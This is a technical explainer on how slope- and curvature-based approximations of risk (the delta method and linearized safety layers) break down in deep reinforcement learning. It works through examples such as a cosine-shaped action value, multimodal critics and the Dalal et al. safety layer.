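# When cheap local approximations of risk break down in deep reinforcement learning

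## Risk in reinforcement learning and how derivatives are used to estimate it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated road or a robot's workspace, and receives a score after each step. Standard methods look for the behaviour that scores best on average. Since a good average can hide a rare disaster, researchers have added measures of risk. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the functions that the agent learns, researchers often estimate risk from derivatives at a single point, using either the slope alone or the slope and the curvature. Such an estimate takes very little computation, but it describes only the area near that point.

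### States, actions and returns

At each step the environment is in some state s. For a car, the state might hold its own position and speed and those of the vehicles nearby. The agent chooses an action a by following its policy π, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a reward r. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

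G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent that needs 15 steps to reach a reward of 1 gets a discounted return of 0.86. Chance enters through the environment, and often through the policy too, so the return varies from run to run. The value V(s) is the average return from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

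Q(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Here E stands for the expected value. Because V and Q are averages, they contain no information on how widely the returns spread.

Many deep reinforcement learning methods train an actor network, which is the policy, together with a critic network, which estimates V or Q from the agent's experience. In some of these methods the critic only supplies a baseline that reduces noise in the training signal, while in others it directly guides the actor's updates. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) describes a setup in which the actor is deterministic and training moves its action along the gradient of Q with respect to the action, to raise the critic's estimate. Methods like this one compute derivatives of the critic throughout training, whether or not the developer is estimating risk.

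### Measures of risk

Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, motivate the subject with a commuter who has an important early meeting. The commuter may well prefer a road that is slower on average to a highway that an overturned truck occasionally blocks.

Suppose a delivery robot's policy earns a return of 10 with probability 0.99, when the robot arrives, and −100 with probability 0.01, when it falls down the stairs. The mean return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. A policy that earns 8 every time has a lower mean, so an agent that maximizes the mean will choose the first policy, even though the robot sometimes falls.

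The variance of the return is Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]. For the robot it is 119.8, of which the rare fall contributes 118.6. A common objective is to maximize E[G] − λVar(G), where the developer sets the weight λ. At λ = 0.01 the robot scores 7.7 and the dull policy 8, so the dull policy now ranks higher. According to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), practitioners in manufacturing and process control prefer this kind of objective because it has a single interpretable parameter and a direct link to the engineering notion of process variability. Prashanth and Fu object that variance also penalizes unusually good outcomes. Few people would call a policy dangerous if it earned 7.8 almost always and 117.8 one time in a hundred, but it would have exactly the same mean and variance as the robot on the stairs.

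Entropic risk averages an exponential of the return and then converts the result back to the scale of returns:

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

For an agent that maximizes returns, a negative β means caution, because exp(βG) is then very large for very low returns. (Prashanth and Fu write the formula for costs, with the signs reversed.) As β approaches 0, the expression approaches the plain mean. Theorists like entropic risk because, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains, it is the only risk measure that satisfies a step-by-step recursion like the one behind ordinary value learning.

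Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return in the worst fraction α of runs. Write q(u) for the u-quantile, the level that a fraction u of the returns do not exceed. Then, up to a choice of sign, *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives CVaR as an average of quantiles:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

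In the example, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% that end in a fall and another 4% that go well, so CVaR at 5% is (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −12. The 5% quantile, known in finance as value at risk, is 10 and does not reflect the risk of falling down the stairs.

A cost limit keeps safety out of the reward. The environment sends a second signal at each step, a cost c, and the developer maximizes E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … and d is the limit. Prashanth and Fu treat a more general problem, with a limit on some measure of risk. They enforce the limit through a multiplier, which is a weight on the risk. The weight rises while the policy's risk is above the limit and falls while it is below. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives typical uses, such as controlling the variance of a car's acceleration for passenger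 comfort, or limiting the CVaR of a portfolio. An expected cost is still an average, however. If a fall has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the robot's expected cost is 0.01 (ignoring discounting), which satisfies any limit above that.

Calculating the worst case over a bounded perturbation requires bounds on the perturbation rather than the probabilities required by the other measures. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies small drones whose position readings may be wrong. If the error δᵢ in reading i satisfies |δᵢ| ≤ κᵢ, the worst case is the minimum of V(s + δ) over all such errors δ.

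Optimizing these quantities exactly is often impractical. Prashanth and Fu note that finding the best mean-variance policy for a discounted problem is NP-hard even with a complete model of the environment, so no fast general method is known. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* describes optimizing CVaR over many steps as challenging.

### Slope, curvature and remainder

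The cheap estimates all start from the Taylor expansion. Take a function f with a known value and known derivatives at a point x, and move away from x by a step δ. To first order,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope of f in each coordinate. The dot product ∇f(x)·δ multiplies each slope by the step δ in that coordinate and adds up the results. Adding this to f(x) gives a linearization, which replaces f with the flat surface that touches it at x. A second-order expansion also adds ½δᵀHδ, where the matrix H holds the second derivatives, so it can account for curvature. The remainder is the difference between f and its expansion.

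How large the remainder gets depends on how fast the slope changes. Suppose the slope is L-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most L times the distance between them. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) calls such a function L-smooth, and *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) proves that a curvature of at most L everywhere is enough to guarantee it. The true change in f is the slope added up along the whole step. A fraction t of the way out, the slope differs from the slope at x by at most Lt‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the step. Treating the slope as constant therefore causes an error of at most

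∫₀¹ Lt‖δ‖² dt = (L/2)‖δ‖²

Suppose f has one input, a slope of 3 at x, and L = 4. For a step of 0.1, the linearization predicts a change of 0.3, with an error of at most 0.02. For a step of 1, it predicts a change of 3, with an error of at most 2. Beyond a step of 1.5, the possible error is larger than the predicted change, so the linearization no longer guarantees that f has increased.

Zongo and colleagues apply the bound in both directions, since the true value may lie above or below the linear estimate. They also point out that the bound can fail for the many neural networks built from piecewise-linear units. The critic's surface is then made of flat pieces, and the slope jumps where they meet, which no finite L can cover. Their substitute bound is the largest change in slope anywhere within reach, multiplied by the size of the step. Halving the step cuts the smooth bound to a quarter,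 but is only guaranteed to cut the substitute to half. If the whole region lies inside one flat piece, the linear estimate matches the critic's output exactly, though the critic itself may be inaccurate.

### The delta method

The delta method turns a slope into a variance. Let the input be X = μ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and write g for the gradient of f at μ. Then:

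f(X) ≈ f(μ) + gᵀε

E[f(X)] ≈ f(μ)

Var(f(X)) ≈ E[(gᵀε)²] = gᵀΣg

With a single input, this is the slope squared times the input variance. A slope of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 give an output variance of 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6.

Measurement scientists call the same rule the "law of propagation of uncertainty". JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from a joint committee of international standards and science bodies, pairs the rule with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random inputs and computes the output for each. The user treats the simulated answer as the reference and accepts the linearized one only if the two agree closely enough. A draft amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds that a strongly nonlinear model needs higher-order terms to estimate the output itself, not only its uncertainty.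 For independent, normally distributed inputs, the main correction to the output estimate is half of each second derivative times the variance of that input, summed over the inputs.

There are many reasons to want such a check in reinforcement learning. At the top of a smooth peak the slope is zero, so the delta method gives a variance of zero, although noise in the input still produces some variance in the output, even when the peak is quadratic. Variance alone also does not describe the tail of a distribution. To turn a variance into an interval that covers 95% of cases, for example, the linearized method in the guide assumes a normal distribution or a t-distribution, both of which have a single central peak. The robot's return is multimodal, with separate peaks at 10 and −100, so a bell curve with mean 8.9 and standard deviation 10.9 looks nothing like it.

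### What a derivative costs and what sampling costs

One way to estimate a gradient is to nudge each input in turn and recompute f. For n inputs this takes n + 1 evaluations, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) points out, and the answer is inexact. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, called backpropagation in neural-network software, instead computes f once, stores the intermediate results, and works backwards through them with the chain rule to get the derivative for every input. The whole gradient then takes at most a constant times as much computation as f itself, however many inputs there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often about 4 to 5. The main drawback is the memory needed to store the intermediate results. Measuring curvature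 requires second derivatives, and a network with a million parameters has a trillion of them, which partly explains why so many methods use only first derivatives.

The alternative is to run the policy many times and count the failures. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, work out how many plain simulation runs it takes to estimate the probability p of a rare event. The relative error after N runs is typically about √((1 − p)/(Np)), so reducing it to 10% takes (1 − p)/(0.01p) runs, or about 100/p when p is small. That means 9,900 runs for the robot on the stairs, and about 100 million for a fall that happens once in a million runs. The 10% is one standard error, so the estimate falls within 10% of p about two times in three. Getting that close 95% of the time takes about four times as many runs. Each run may require hundreds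 of evaluations of the actor, one per step, whereas the gradient takes about as much computation as a handful of evaluations of the critic.

Small samples can also miss rare failures entirely. In a batch of 100 runs, the robot has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never falling, in which case the sample mean is 10 and the sample variance is 0.

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of derivatives over sampling. Norden and colleagues describe adaptive multilevel splitting, which moves simulations towards dangerous situations in stages. For an event of probability p, its relative variance grows with log(1/p), while that of plain simulation grows with 1/p. The backward pass takes little compute because the developer has already done the runs that trained the critic. If those runs included no falls, the critic had none to learn from, and its slope is poor evidence about the risk on the stairs.

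### Five variables to expand in

Developers take the expansion in five different variables, and the step δ has a different meaning in each.

| Variable | What the step stands for | Function to differentiate | What the expansion estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Noise in the motors, or a correction to an unsafe command | Action value, or a learned safety signal | Variance of the outcome, or whether an action breaks a limit |
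| Observed state | Sensor error or tampering | Critic | Worst case within the error bounds |
| Policy's parameters | One training update | Expected return and expected cost | Whether the updated policy respects its cost limit |
| Critic's parameters | Doubt about the fitted weights | Critic's output | Uncertainty about a value |
| Risk-aversion parameter β | Distance from β = 0 | Entropic risk | Risk-adjusted return from a mean and a variance |

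The hardware or the surroundings often determine the size of a step in the action or the observed state. Zongo and colleagues, for instance, base their position bounds on reported GPS errors in cities, citing 10 to 60 metres between tall buildings. The developer can't shrink such a step to keep the approximation accurate, but can choose the size of an update to the policy's parameters. This is usually done with a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. The distance is typically measured by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For the critic's parameters, the delta method needs a covariance matrix for the weights, which the developer must also estimate.

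Expanding in β uses derivatives at β = 0 that come from the moments of the return, so it doesn't involve the slope of a network. Prashanth and Fu show that the first terms are the mean plus β/2 times the variance. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation* (2025) uses the same link to present its exponential criterion as a generalization of mean-variance optimization. The developer can choose a small β, but the approximation's accuracy depends on β times the spread of the returns, and the returns of the robot's two outcomes differ by 110.

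When the function is a learned critic, there is a second source of error besides the remainder, because the critic's value and slope can differ from those of the true action-value function. The bound (L/2)‖δ‖² doesn't cover this error, since it limits only the gap between the critic and its own linearization. For this reason, *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* treats the critic's gradient as a noisy estimate and warns that an overly aggressive actor might exploit large, spurious gradients.

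## Variance under action noise, estimated from the slope of the action value

A robot rarely carries out exactly the action its policy chooses, because motors overshoot and wheels slip. Suppose the policy chooses the action μ and the robot carries out μ + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If g is the slope of the action value at μ, the delta method estimates the resulting variance of the action value as gᵀΣg.

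Even a perfect version of this estimate would cover only part of the variance of the return. Since the action value is itself an average, the full variance from a given state has two terms:

Var(G) = Var(Q(s, μ + ε)) + E[Var(G | ε)]

The first term measures how much the expected return varies with the motor error in this step, and the second measures the randomness in the return that remains after the error has occurred. If the delivery robot has a 1% chance of falling down the stairs whatever its motors do in this step, Q does not depend on the action and the first term is zero, but the variance of the return is still 119.8. The rest of this section is about the first term, because an expansion of Q in the action cannot estimate the second.

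### The exact variance of a quadratic

If Q is a quadratic function of the action, a second-order expansion has no remainder. Leaving out the state, and writing H for the matrix of second derivatives at μ,

Q(μ + ε) = Q(μ) + gᵀε + ½εᵀHε

The mean and the variance are then exactly

E[Q(μ + ε)] = Q(μ) + ½ tr(HΣ)

Var(Q(μ + ε)) = gᵀΣg + ½ tr((HΣ)²)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The reason is easiest to see with a single motor, whose noise has standard deviation σ. The linear part gε has variance g²σ². For Gaussian noise, ε² has variance 2σ⁴, so the curved part ½Hε² has variance ½H²σ⁴. The two parts are uncorrelated, because their covariance depends on the average of ε³, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. The variances therefore simply add.

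Halving the standard deviation of the noise cuts the slope's contribution to the variance to a quarter and the curvature's to a sixteenth. This is the usual reason for ignoring curvature when the noise is small, and it holds as long as the slope isn't small too. With several motors, the effects of curvatures of opposite sign can cancel in the mean but not in the variance. For example, at a saddle point with curvature 2 in one direction and −2 in the other, and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each, the mean doesn't shift, but the variance is 4σ⁴.

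In some real problems, the action value Q is quadratic in the action. Ciosek and Whiteson (2018), in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Even in this model, the algebra soon becomes tedious. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies the variance of training gradients, rather than risk, in a problem of this kind. It derives one component of the variance exactly but estimates another from samples to avoid integrating fourth-order terms.

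### The slope at a peak

The delta method, as noted earlier, gives a variance of zero at the top of a smooth peak. Training pushes the actor towards just such peaks, so the first-order estimate reports no risk at precisely the actions that a well-trained actor chooses. (The exception is an action at the limit of the allowed range, where Q may still be rising.)

If Q(a) = cos(10a) and the actor is at a = 0, the action value is at its maximum of 1. The slope is 0 and the curvature is −100, so the second-order variance is ½ × 100² × σ⁴ = 5000σ⁴. The true variance is ½(1 − exp(−100σ²))².

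| Standard deviation of the noise | Variance from the slope | Variance from slope and curvature | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.00080 | 0.00077 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 312.5 | 0.50 |

The second-order estimate of the variance is about 4% too high with noise of 0.02, which is good enough for most purposes, but it is too high by a factor of 625 with noise of 0.5. The latter estimate is also impossible, because the action value stays between −1 and 1 and so can't have a variance above 1. The estimated mean is 1 − 12.5 = −11.5, although the true mean is almost exactly 0 and the action value never drops below −1. The parabola that matches the cosine at its peak keeps falling, while the cosine turns back up at a = 0.31 and reaches its next peak at 0.63, and noise of 0.5 regularly moves the action that far.

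The slope alone can also overestimate the variance. Halfway down the side of the peak, at a = 0.157, the slope is −10 and the curvature is 0, so both estimates equal 100σ². At σ = 0.02 this gives 0.040, close to the true variance of 0.038. At σ = 0.5 it gives 25, but the true variance is again 0.5. A developer who used the slope to compare these two actions under heavy noise would estimate the risk as 0 at the peak and 25 on its side, although the two are equally risky.

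### Training methods built on the same expansion

Published work mostly uses these expansions in training, where the noise usually comes from the policy, which varies its actions slightly for exploration. The mathematics is the same as for noisy motors.

Ciosek and Whiteson's expected policy gradients average over all the actions the policy might have taken, whereas ordinary policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient from the single action the agent took. For a Gaussian policy and a critic that is quadratic in the action, they compute this average exactly. For any other smooth critic, they replace the critic with its second-order expansion at the policy's mean. The slope determines how to move the mean, and the curvature determines how to change the spread. They don't derive a variance formula for risk, but the quadratic results above follow from the same expansion. The method reduces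 the policy's spread at sharp peaks of the critic and increases it at the bottom of valleys, where the agent has most to gain from leaving. In their experiments, it beat a standard deterministic method with conventional exploration noise on six simulated control tasks.

The curvature takes little computation here because the matrix H has only one row and one column per action dimension. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner often used as a test, H is 6 by 6. But Ciosek and Whiteson warn that H is always zero if the critic consists of ReLU units, a very common piecewise-linear type. For such critics, they suggest evaluating Q at random actions around the mean and fitting a quadratic to the results.

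The slope alone is an unreliable guide to variance at the peaks of a ReLU critic. Each peak is either a flat piece, where the slope is zero, or a kink, where the slope changes from positive to negative. For a tent-shaped peak, Q(a) = −k|a|, the slope just to either side of the tip gives a variance of k²σ², about 2.8 times the true figure. So with these critics, the first-order estimate can jump between far too low and far too high when the actor's output shifts slightly.

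Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, avoid the expansion by having the network learn a different function. Their smoothed action value is the expected return when the agent aims at a and the noise decides what it actually does:

Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s, a + ε)]

They show that Q̃ satisfies its own step-by-step recursion, so a network can learn it directly from experience. They also prove that

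∂Q̃/∂Σ = ½ ∂²Q̃/∂a²

By the theorem, a small increase in the noise variance changes the expected return at a rate of half the curvature of the smoothed function Q̃. This is exact for noise of any size. The derivative of the ½ tr(HΣ) term above has the same form, but it uses the curvature of the original Q and is exact only for a quadratic. For the cosine, Q̃(a) = exp(−50σ²) cos(10a), so with σ = 0.5 the smoothed curvature at the peak is −0.0004, compared with −100 for the original Q. More noise would hardly lower the expected return any further, because the noise has already averaged out the peaks and valleys.

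Nachum and colleagues use this to learn both the mean and the spread of a policy, and report significantly better results on standard control benchmarks. Their method estimates Q̃, the mean action value under noise, but not the variance. In principle, a developer could also get the variance by training a second network to estimate the smoothed value of Q² and subtracting the square of Q̃ from its output.

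Garibbo, Robeyns and Aitchison (2023), in *Taylor TD-learning*, apply a first-order expansion to the critic's own training. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts the critic by a product of two factors: the error in its current prediction, and the derivative of that prediction with respect to the weights. Both factors depend on the action. Call them u and v, with slopes u′ and v′ in the action. For a single motor, expanding each to first order and averaging over the noise gives

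E[(u + εu′)(v + εv′)] = uv + σ²u′v′

If u and v were both the action value minus its mean, the second term would be the delta-method variance. Here it is a correction that lets one update replace many updates at nearby actions. Garibbo and colleagues found that their updates varied less than ordinary sampled ones, and that their algorithm matched or outperformed several strong baselines. The algorithm needs a differentiable model of the environment, which the agent has to learn. They apply the same correction to noise in the state, but expect it to work only for states close to those the agent has visited.

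A rough expansion does less harm in these methods than in a risk estimate. Ciosek and Whiteson compare theirs to Newton's method, which optimizes a complicated function by repeatedly fitting a quadratic and taking a step, so each step can correct an error in the one before. When a developer uses the variance to decide whether a robot may act, there is no later step to correct an error in the estimate.

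### Action values with several peaks

The cosine matters in practice because trained critics don't always have a single broad peak. A drone flying straight at an obstacle, for example, can pass on the left or the right, but the actions in between lead to a crash. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, trained a simulated quadrotor on a task like this. From almost the same starting position, it sometimes went one way around and sometimes the other. They note that the set of safe actions is in general disconnected. A policy with a single Gaussian peak can't cover both routes without also giving some probability to the unsafe actions between them.

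Their comparison of policy types fits this account. On a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 5, a diffusion policy, which can represent several clusters of actions, earned a reward of 36.3 with a cost of 1.6. A Gaussian policy earned 30.9 with a cost of 8.3. The two policies also had different training rules, so the ability to represent several clusters may not explain the whole gap.

In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) plotted action values against actions to see the peaks directly. They modified four standard simulated tasks so that only actions inside certain spheres had any effect. The plots for a double pendulum and a one-legged hopper show several separate peaks. On a similarly restricted single pendulum, they found an actor trained by TD3, a popular deterministic method, at one of the lower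 peaks.

Jain and colleagues' remedy, SAVO, trains several actors in sequence. The first follows the critic's gradient uphill as usual. Each later actor does the same on a copy of the critic in which all values below that of the best action found so far are raised to that level, which removes the lower peaks. The agent then takes the proposed action with the highest action value. Across seven tasks with ten random seeds each, SAVO outperformed both single actors and methods that tried extra actions near the actor's choice. Among three sizes of agent, the return rose from about 1,108 for the smallest to 3,517 for the largest, while the time needed to choose an action doubled. Jain and colleagues also removed two of the three actors from a fully trained agent. Performance dropped sharply even though the critic was unchanged, so the critic was already good and the remaining actor had been failing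 to find the good actions.

The experiments measured returns rather than variance, but a local variance estimate would also miss nearby valleys and better peaks. At a lower peak the slope is zero, just as it is at the highest one, and the curvature describes only that peak. Neither contains information about the surrounding terrain, even if motor noise regularly carries the robot there.

It is less clear how common such landscapes are. Jain and colleagues designed the restricted tasks to have many peaks. On the original versions, ordinary methods did as well as SAVO, and the plot for the unrestricted single pendulum shows one peak. SAVO did learn faster on three tasks that had not been altered to add peaks, in which a robot hand opens a door, turns a pen or hammers a nail. Jain and colleagues think this is because similar finger movements can lead to a firm grasp, a miss or a dropped object,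 but they inferred this from the results and did not map the peaks.

*Deep Hedging under Non-Convexity* (Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn by gradient descent how to offset the risk of a financial contract. It shows that if trading costs are convex and the investor's utility is increasing and concave, the search over trading strategies is a convex problem, so a local method can reach the best strategy. Non-convex costs and regulatory limits can create several peaks in the objective. In test markets built to have such peaks, the gradient-trained networks settled on poor strategies, while a system based on tree search, which compares distant actions instead of following a slope, consistently found near-optimal ones.

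It doesn't take several peaks to trap an actor. Perrin-Gilbert (2024), in *AFU*, gives a tiny example in which soft actor-critic fails. This widely used algorithm trains a random policy and encourages it to keep its actions spread out. The task lasts one step, with an action between −1 and 1 and the reward

R(a) = 5 − 100(a − 0.1)² if a ≥ −0.6, and 0 otherwise

The best action is 0.1, which earns 5. The reward falls to −44 just to the right of −0.6 and jumps to 0 at −0.6. After 20,000 training steps, the critic matches this function very closely, but the policy ends up on the flat stretch to the left of the jump.

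The mean formula for a quadratic helps explain why. A Gaussian policy centred on the best action has an average reward of about 5 − 100σ², which is negative once σ is above 0.22. Early in training the policy is wide, so it does better on the flat stretch. Later the policy narrows and would do better at 0.1, but by then the steep drop in the critic keeps it from moving there. When Perrin-Gilbert held the centre of the policy at 0, its training loss became much smaller, which confirms that the algorithm had been stuck. His own algorithm escapes by separately estimating where the best action lies and removing any part of the gradient that points away from it.

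Now suppose that a developer estimates the risk on the flat stretch, at a = −0.8, with noise of 0.1. (The entropy target in the experiment implies a spread of about that size.) The slope and the curvature are both zero, so even the second-order variance is zero. But about 2.3% of actions land beyond −0.6, where the reward is close to −44 near the edge, and the true variance is about 34. For the cosine, adding the curvature gave an estimate that was far too high. Here it gives one that is far too low, and the critic's accuracy doesn't help, since the drop lies outside the neighbourhood that the derivatives describe. (Sudden drops of this kind have a section of their own below.)

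Perrin-Gilbert also found little difference between his versions with and without the escape mechanism on seven standard simulated tasks, possibly because local peaks seldom cause trouble in those tasks. This finding agrees with Jain and colleagues' results on unmodified tasks. A local variance estimate's good results on the usual benchmarks might therefore be due to the choice of tasks rather than the quality of the estimate.

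### Expanding at the point of failure

Structural engineers have used local expansions to estimate risk since the 1970s, but they expand around a point where the design fails. In the first-order reliability method (FORM), they convert the uncertain loads and strengths into standard normal variables and search for the most probable failure point, which is the point on the boundary of failure closest to the average case. Treating the boundary as flat there gives a failure probability of Φ(−β), where β is the point's distance from the average case and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Second-order methods (SORM) add the curvature of the boundary. Expanding at the boundary of failure, rather than where the design performs best, avoids the trouble with peaks. It still fails when there are several most probable failure points. If a robot arm hits something whenever its motor error exceeds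 three standard deviations in either direction, an expansion at one of the two points gives a probability of 0.00135, half the true 0.0027. An engineer who knows about both points can add the two probabilities, but a local search starting from one place may find only one of them. Some second-order formulas can also return probabilities below 0 or above 1 when the boundary curves strongly, much as the cosine example produced a variance of 312.5.

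### Sampling the critic instead

A brief search found no study in deep reinforcement learning that directly compares slope-based and sampled estimates of the variance under action noise, and nobody seems to have measured the slope-based estimate's error on a working robot. Garibbo and colleagues come closest, but they compare the variance of training updates. The case against the slope-based estimate therefore rests on the mathematics and the evidence about peaks.

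Such a comparison would be easy to run. The developer draws a few hundred values of ε, evaluates the critic at every μ + ε in one batch, and computes the variance of the results. This takes far less computation than running the policy hundreds of times, because it needs no simulation. It also uses no derivatives, so flat tops, kinks and extra peaks cause no special difficulty.

Sampling isn't always the better choice, though. For the cosine with noise of 0.5, 100 draws give the variance with a typical error of about 7%, while the second-order expansion is useless. With noise of 0.02, the expansion is only 4% off, but the typical error from 100 draws is more than a third because a few unusually large values of ε contribute most of the variance. It is sensible to compute both, much as the measurement guide pairs the linearized rule with a simulation. If they disagree by more than the sampling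 error, the noise is too large for the expansion.

Li and colleagues found in an experiment with a simulated quadrotor that the choice of actions to sample also matters. Their safety critic predicts the worst future violation after each action, so lower values are safer. To decide whether a state is safe, the method takes the lowest value among eight candidate actions, one drawn from the policy and seven made by adding Gaussian noise to that action. When they drew all eight from the policy instead, the average distance from the target at the end of a flight rose from 0.32 to 1.79. They attribute this to the policy's samples clustering around its peaks and missing safer actions in between.

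The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Drawing from the policy alone also reduced the number of flights with a safety violation from 11 to 3 out of 500. Missing the safer actions would make the method too cautious, which fits this drop. But an appendix to the same paper suggests that taking the lowest of several policy samples makes the estimate too optimistic. The experiment does show that the source of the samples can change the whole system's behaviour. For the variance under motor noise, the right source is motor noise measured on the robot, not the policy's own exploration.

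The width of the added noise also affected the final distance, which with eight candidates was 0.65 for noise of 0.1, 0.32 for 0.3 and 1.23 for 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that the narrow noise stayed too close to the policy's preferred action, while the wide noise reached actions for which the critic's predictions were poor. The second problem applies to any variance estimated by sampling a critic's values. Wide noise includes actions outside the small neighbourhood where an expansion works, but the agent may have hardly ever tried some of them.

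## A safety layer that treats the safety signal as linear in the action

A safety layer sits between the policy and the motors and checks each proposed action against a local approximation. If the approximation predicts that the action will break a limit, the layer changes the action, whereas a variance estimate only describes the risk. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version that later benchmarks use as a standard baseline. The goal was to keep the agent within its limits at every step, even while it is learning. This is stricter than a limit on expected cost, which other methods linearize when they update the policy's parameters.

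### How the layer corrects an action

The method needs a safety signal c(s), a measurable quantity that must stay at or below a limit C. It could be the temperature in a data centre, or minus the distance to a wall. The layer predicts the signal one step ahead as

c(s, a) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

A small neural network takes in the state and outputs g(s), which holds one slope for each component of the action. The prediction can therefore depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is always linear in the action.

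The network learns these slopes before reinforcement learning begins. In each task, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, recorded the signal before and after every step, and fitted the model by least squares. Fitting the model doesn't require knowing which policy produced the data, so a company could in principle use old operating logs.

When the policy proposes an action μ, the layer looks for the closest action that satisfies c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ C. Because the model is linear, the allowed actions all lie on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space), and the shortest way there is straight along g:

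λ = max(0, (c(s) + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg)

a* = μ − λg

The calculation takes three lines of code. The numerator is the amount by which the predicted signal exceeds the limit. If the prediction is within the limit, λ is zero and the layer leaves the action unchanged.

When there are several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This gives the right action if at most one limit binds at a time. Suppose an agent in a corner may move at most 0.2 towards either of two perpendicular walls, and the policy proposes (0.5, 0.4). The layer corrects only the larger excess and returns (0.2, 0.4), which still exceeds the limit for the second wall. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their tasks, and they suggest treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single signal.

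### What the fitted slope leaves out

The network that outputs g(s) does not take the action as an input, so it gives the same slope for every action in a given state. Least squares makes that slope an average over the training data, so g(s) is not the derivative of the signal at the proposed action, even though the model looks like a linearization.

If a single motor takes random actions a, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the signal's true change is d + ka + ½ha² + ma³, then the best-fitting slope is k + 0.6m. This is the average of a times the change, divided by the average of a². The drift d and the curvature h drop out because the averages of a and a³ are both zero, so the layer's predictions include neither.

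Suppose the signal is 0.5 and the limit is 0.8, with a slope k of 1, a curvature h of 2, and no drift or cubic term. The policy proposes an action of 0.6. The linear model predicts a signal of 1.1, 0.3 above the limit, so the layer reduces the action to 0.3, for which the model predicts a signal of 0.8. The true signal is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3² = 0.89, which breaks the limit. The largest safe action is about 0.24, which the layer would have output if the developer had set the limit 0.06 lower.

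If the curvature were −2 instead, the layer would be too cautious. The proposed action of 0.6 would give a true signal of 0.74, which is safe, but the layer would still reduce the action to 0.3.

Using the exact derivative at the proposed action doesn't necessarily help. With the original curvature of 2, the signal at 0.6 is 1.46 and its slope is 2.2, so linearizing there happens to give the same action as before, 0.6 − 0.66/2.2 = 0.3. Linearizing again at 0.3 removes most of the error in this case, giving an action of 0.244 and a true signal of 0.803.

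Drift is often the larger problem. The model predicts that an action of zero will leave the signal unchanged, even if a vehicle is already coasting towards a wall. The safety margin therefore has to cover the vehicle's stopping distance, v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its maximum deceleration. Doubling the speed requires four times the margin. With b = 1, a margin of 0.05 is enough only for speeds up to about 0.32.

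### The original experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a target while staying inside an interval or a cube with sides of length 1. In the other two, it fires the thrusters of a spaceship that must reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The margin was 0.1 on each side for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship, whose corridor was 1 wide.

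Across 10 random seeds per task, the agent with the layer never broke a limit. The same learning algorithm without the layer often did, and so did a version with a penalty for going near the walls, even with the best of six penalty distances. The layer also sped up learning. Each episode ended at the first violation, so the unprotected spaceship seldom reached its target, and only the agent with the layer learned the spaceship tasks.

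These are favourable conditions for a linear model. The agent controls at most three numbers, the physics is smooth, and the walls don't move. In the ball tasks the action sets the velocity, so the ball nearly stops when the action is zero, and the model can ignore drift with little error. The spaceship coasts when the action is zero, but the margin was evidently large enough to absorb the error.

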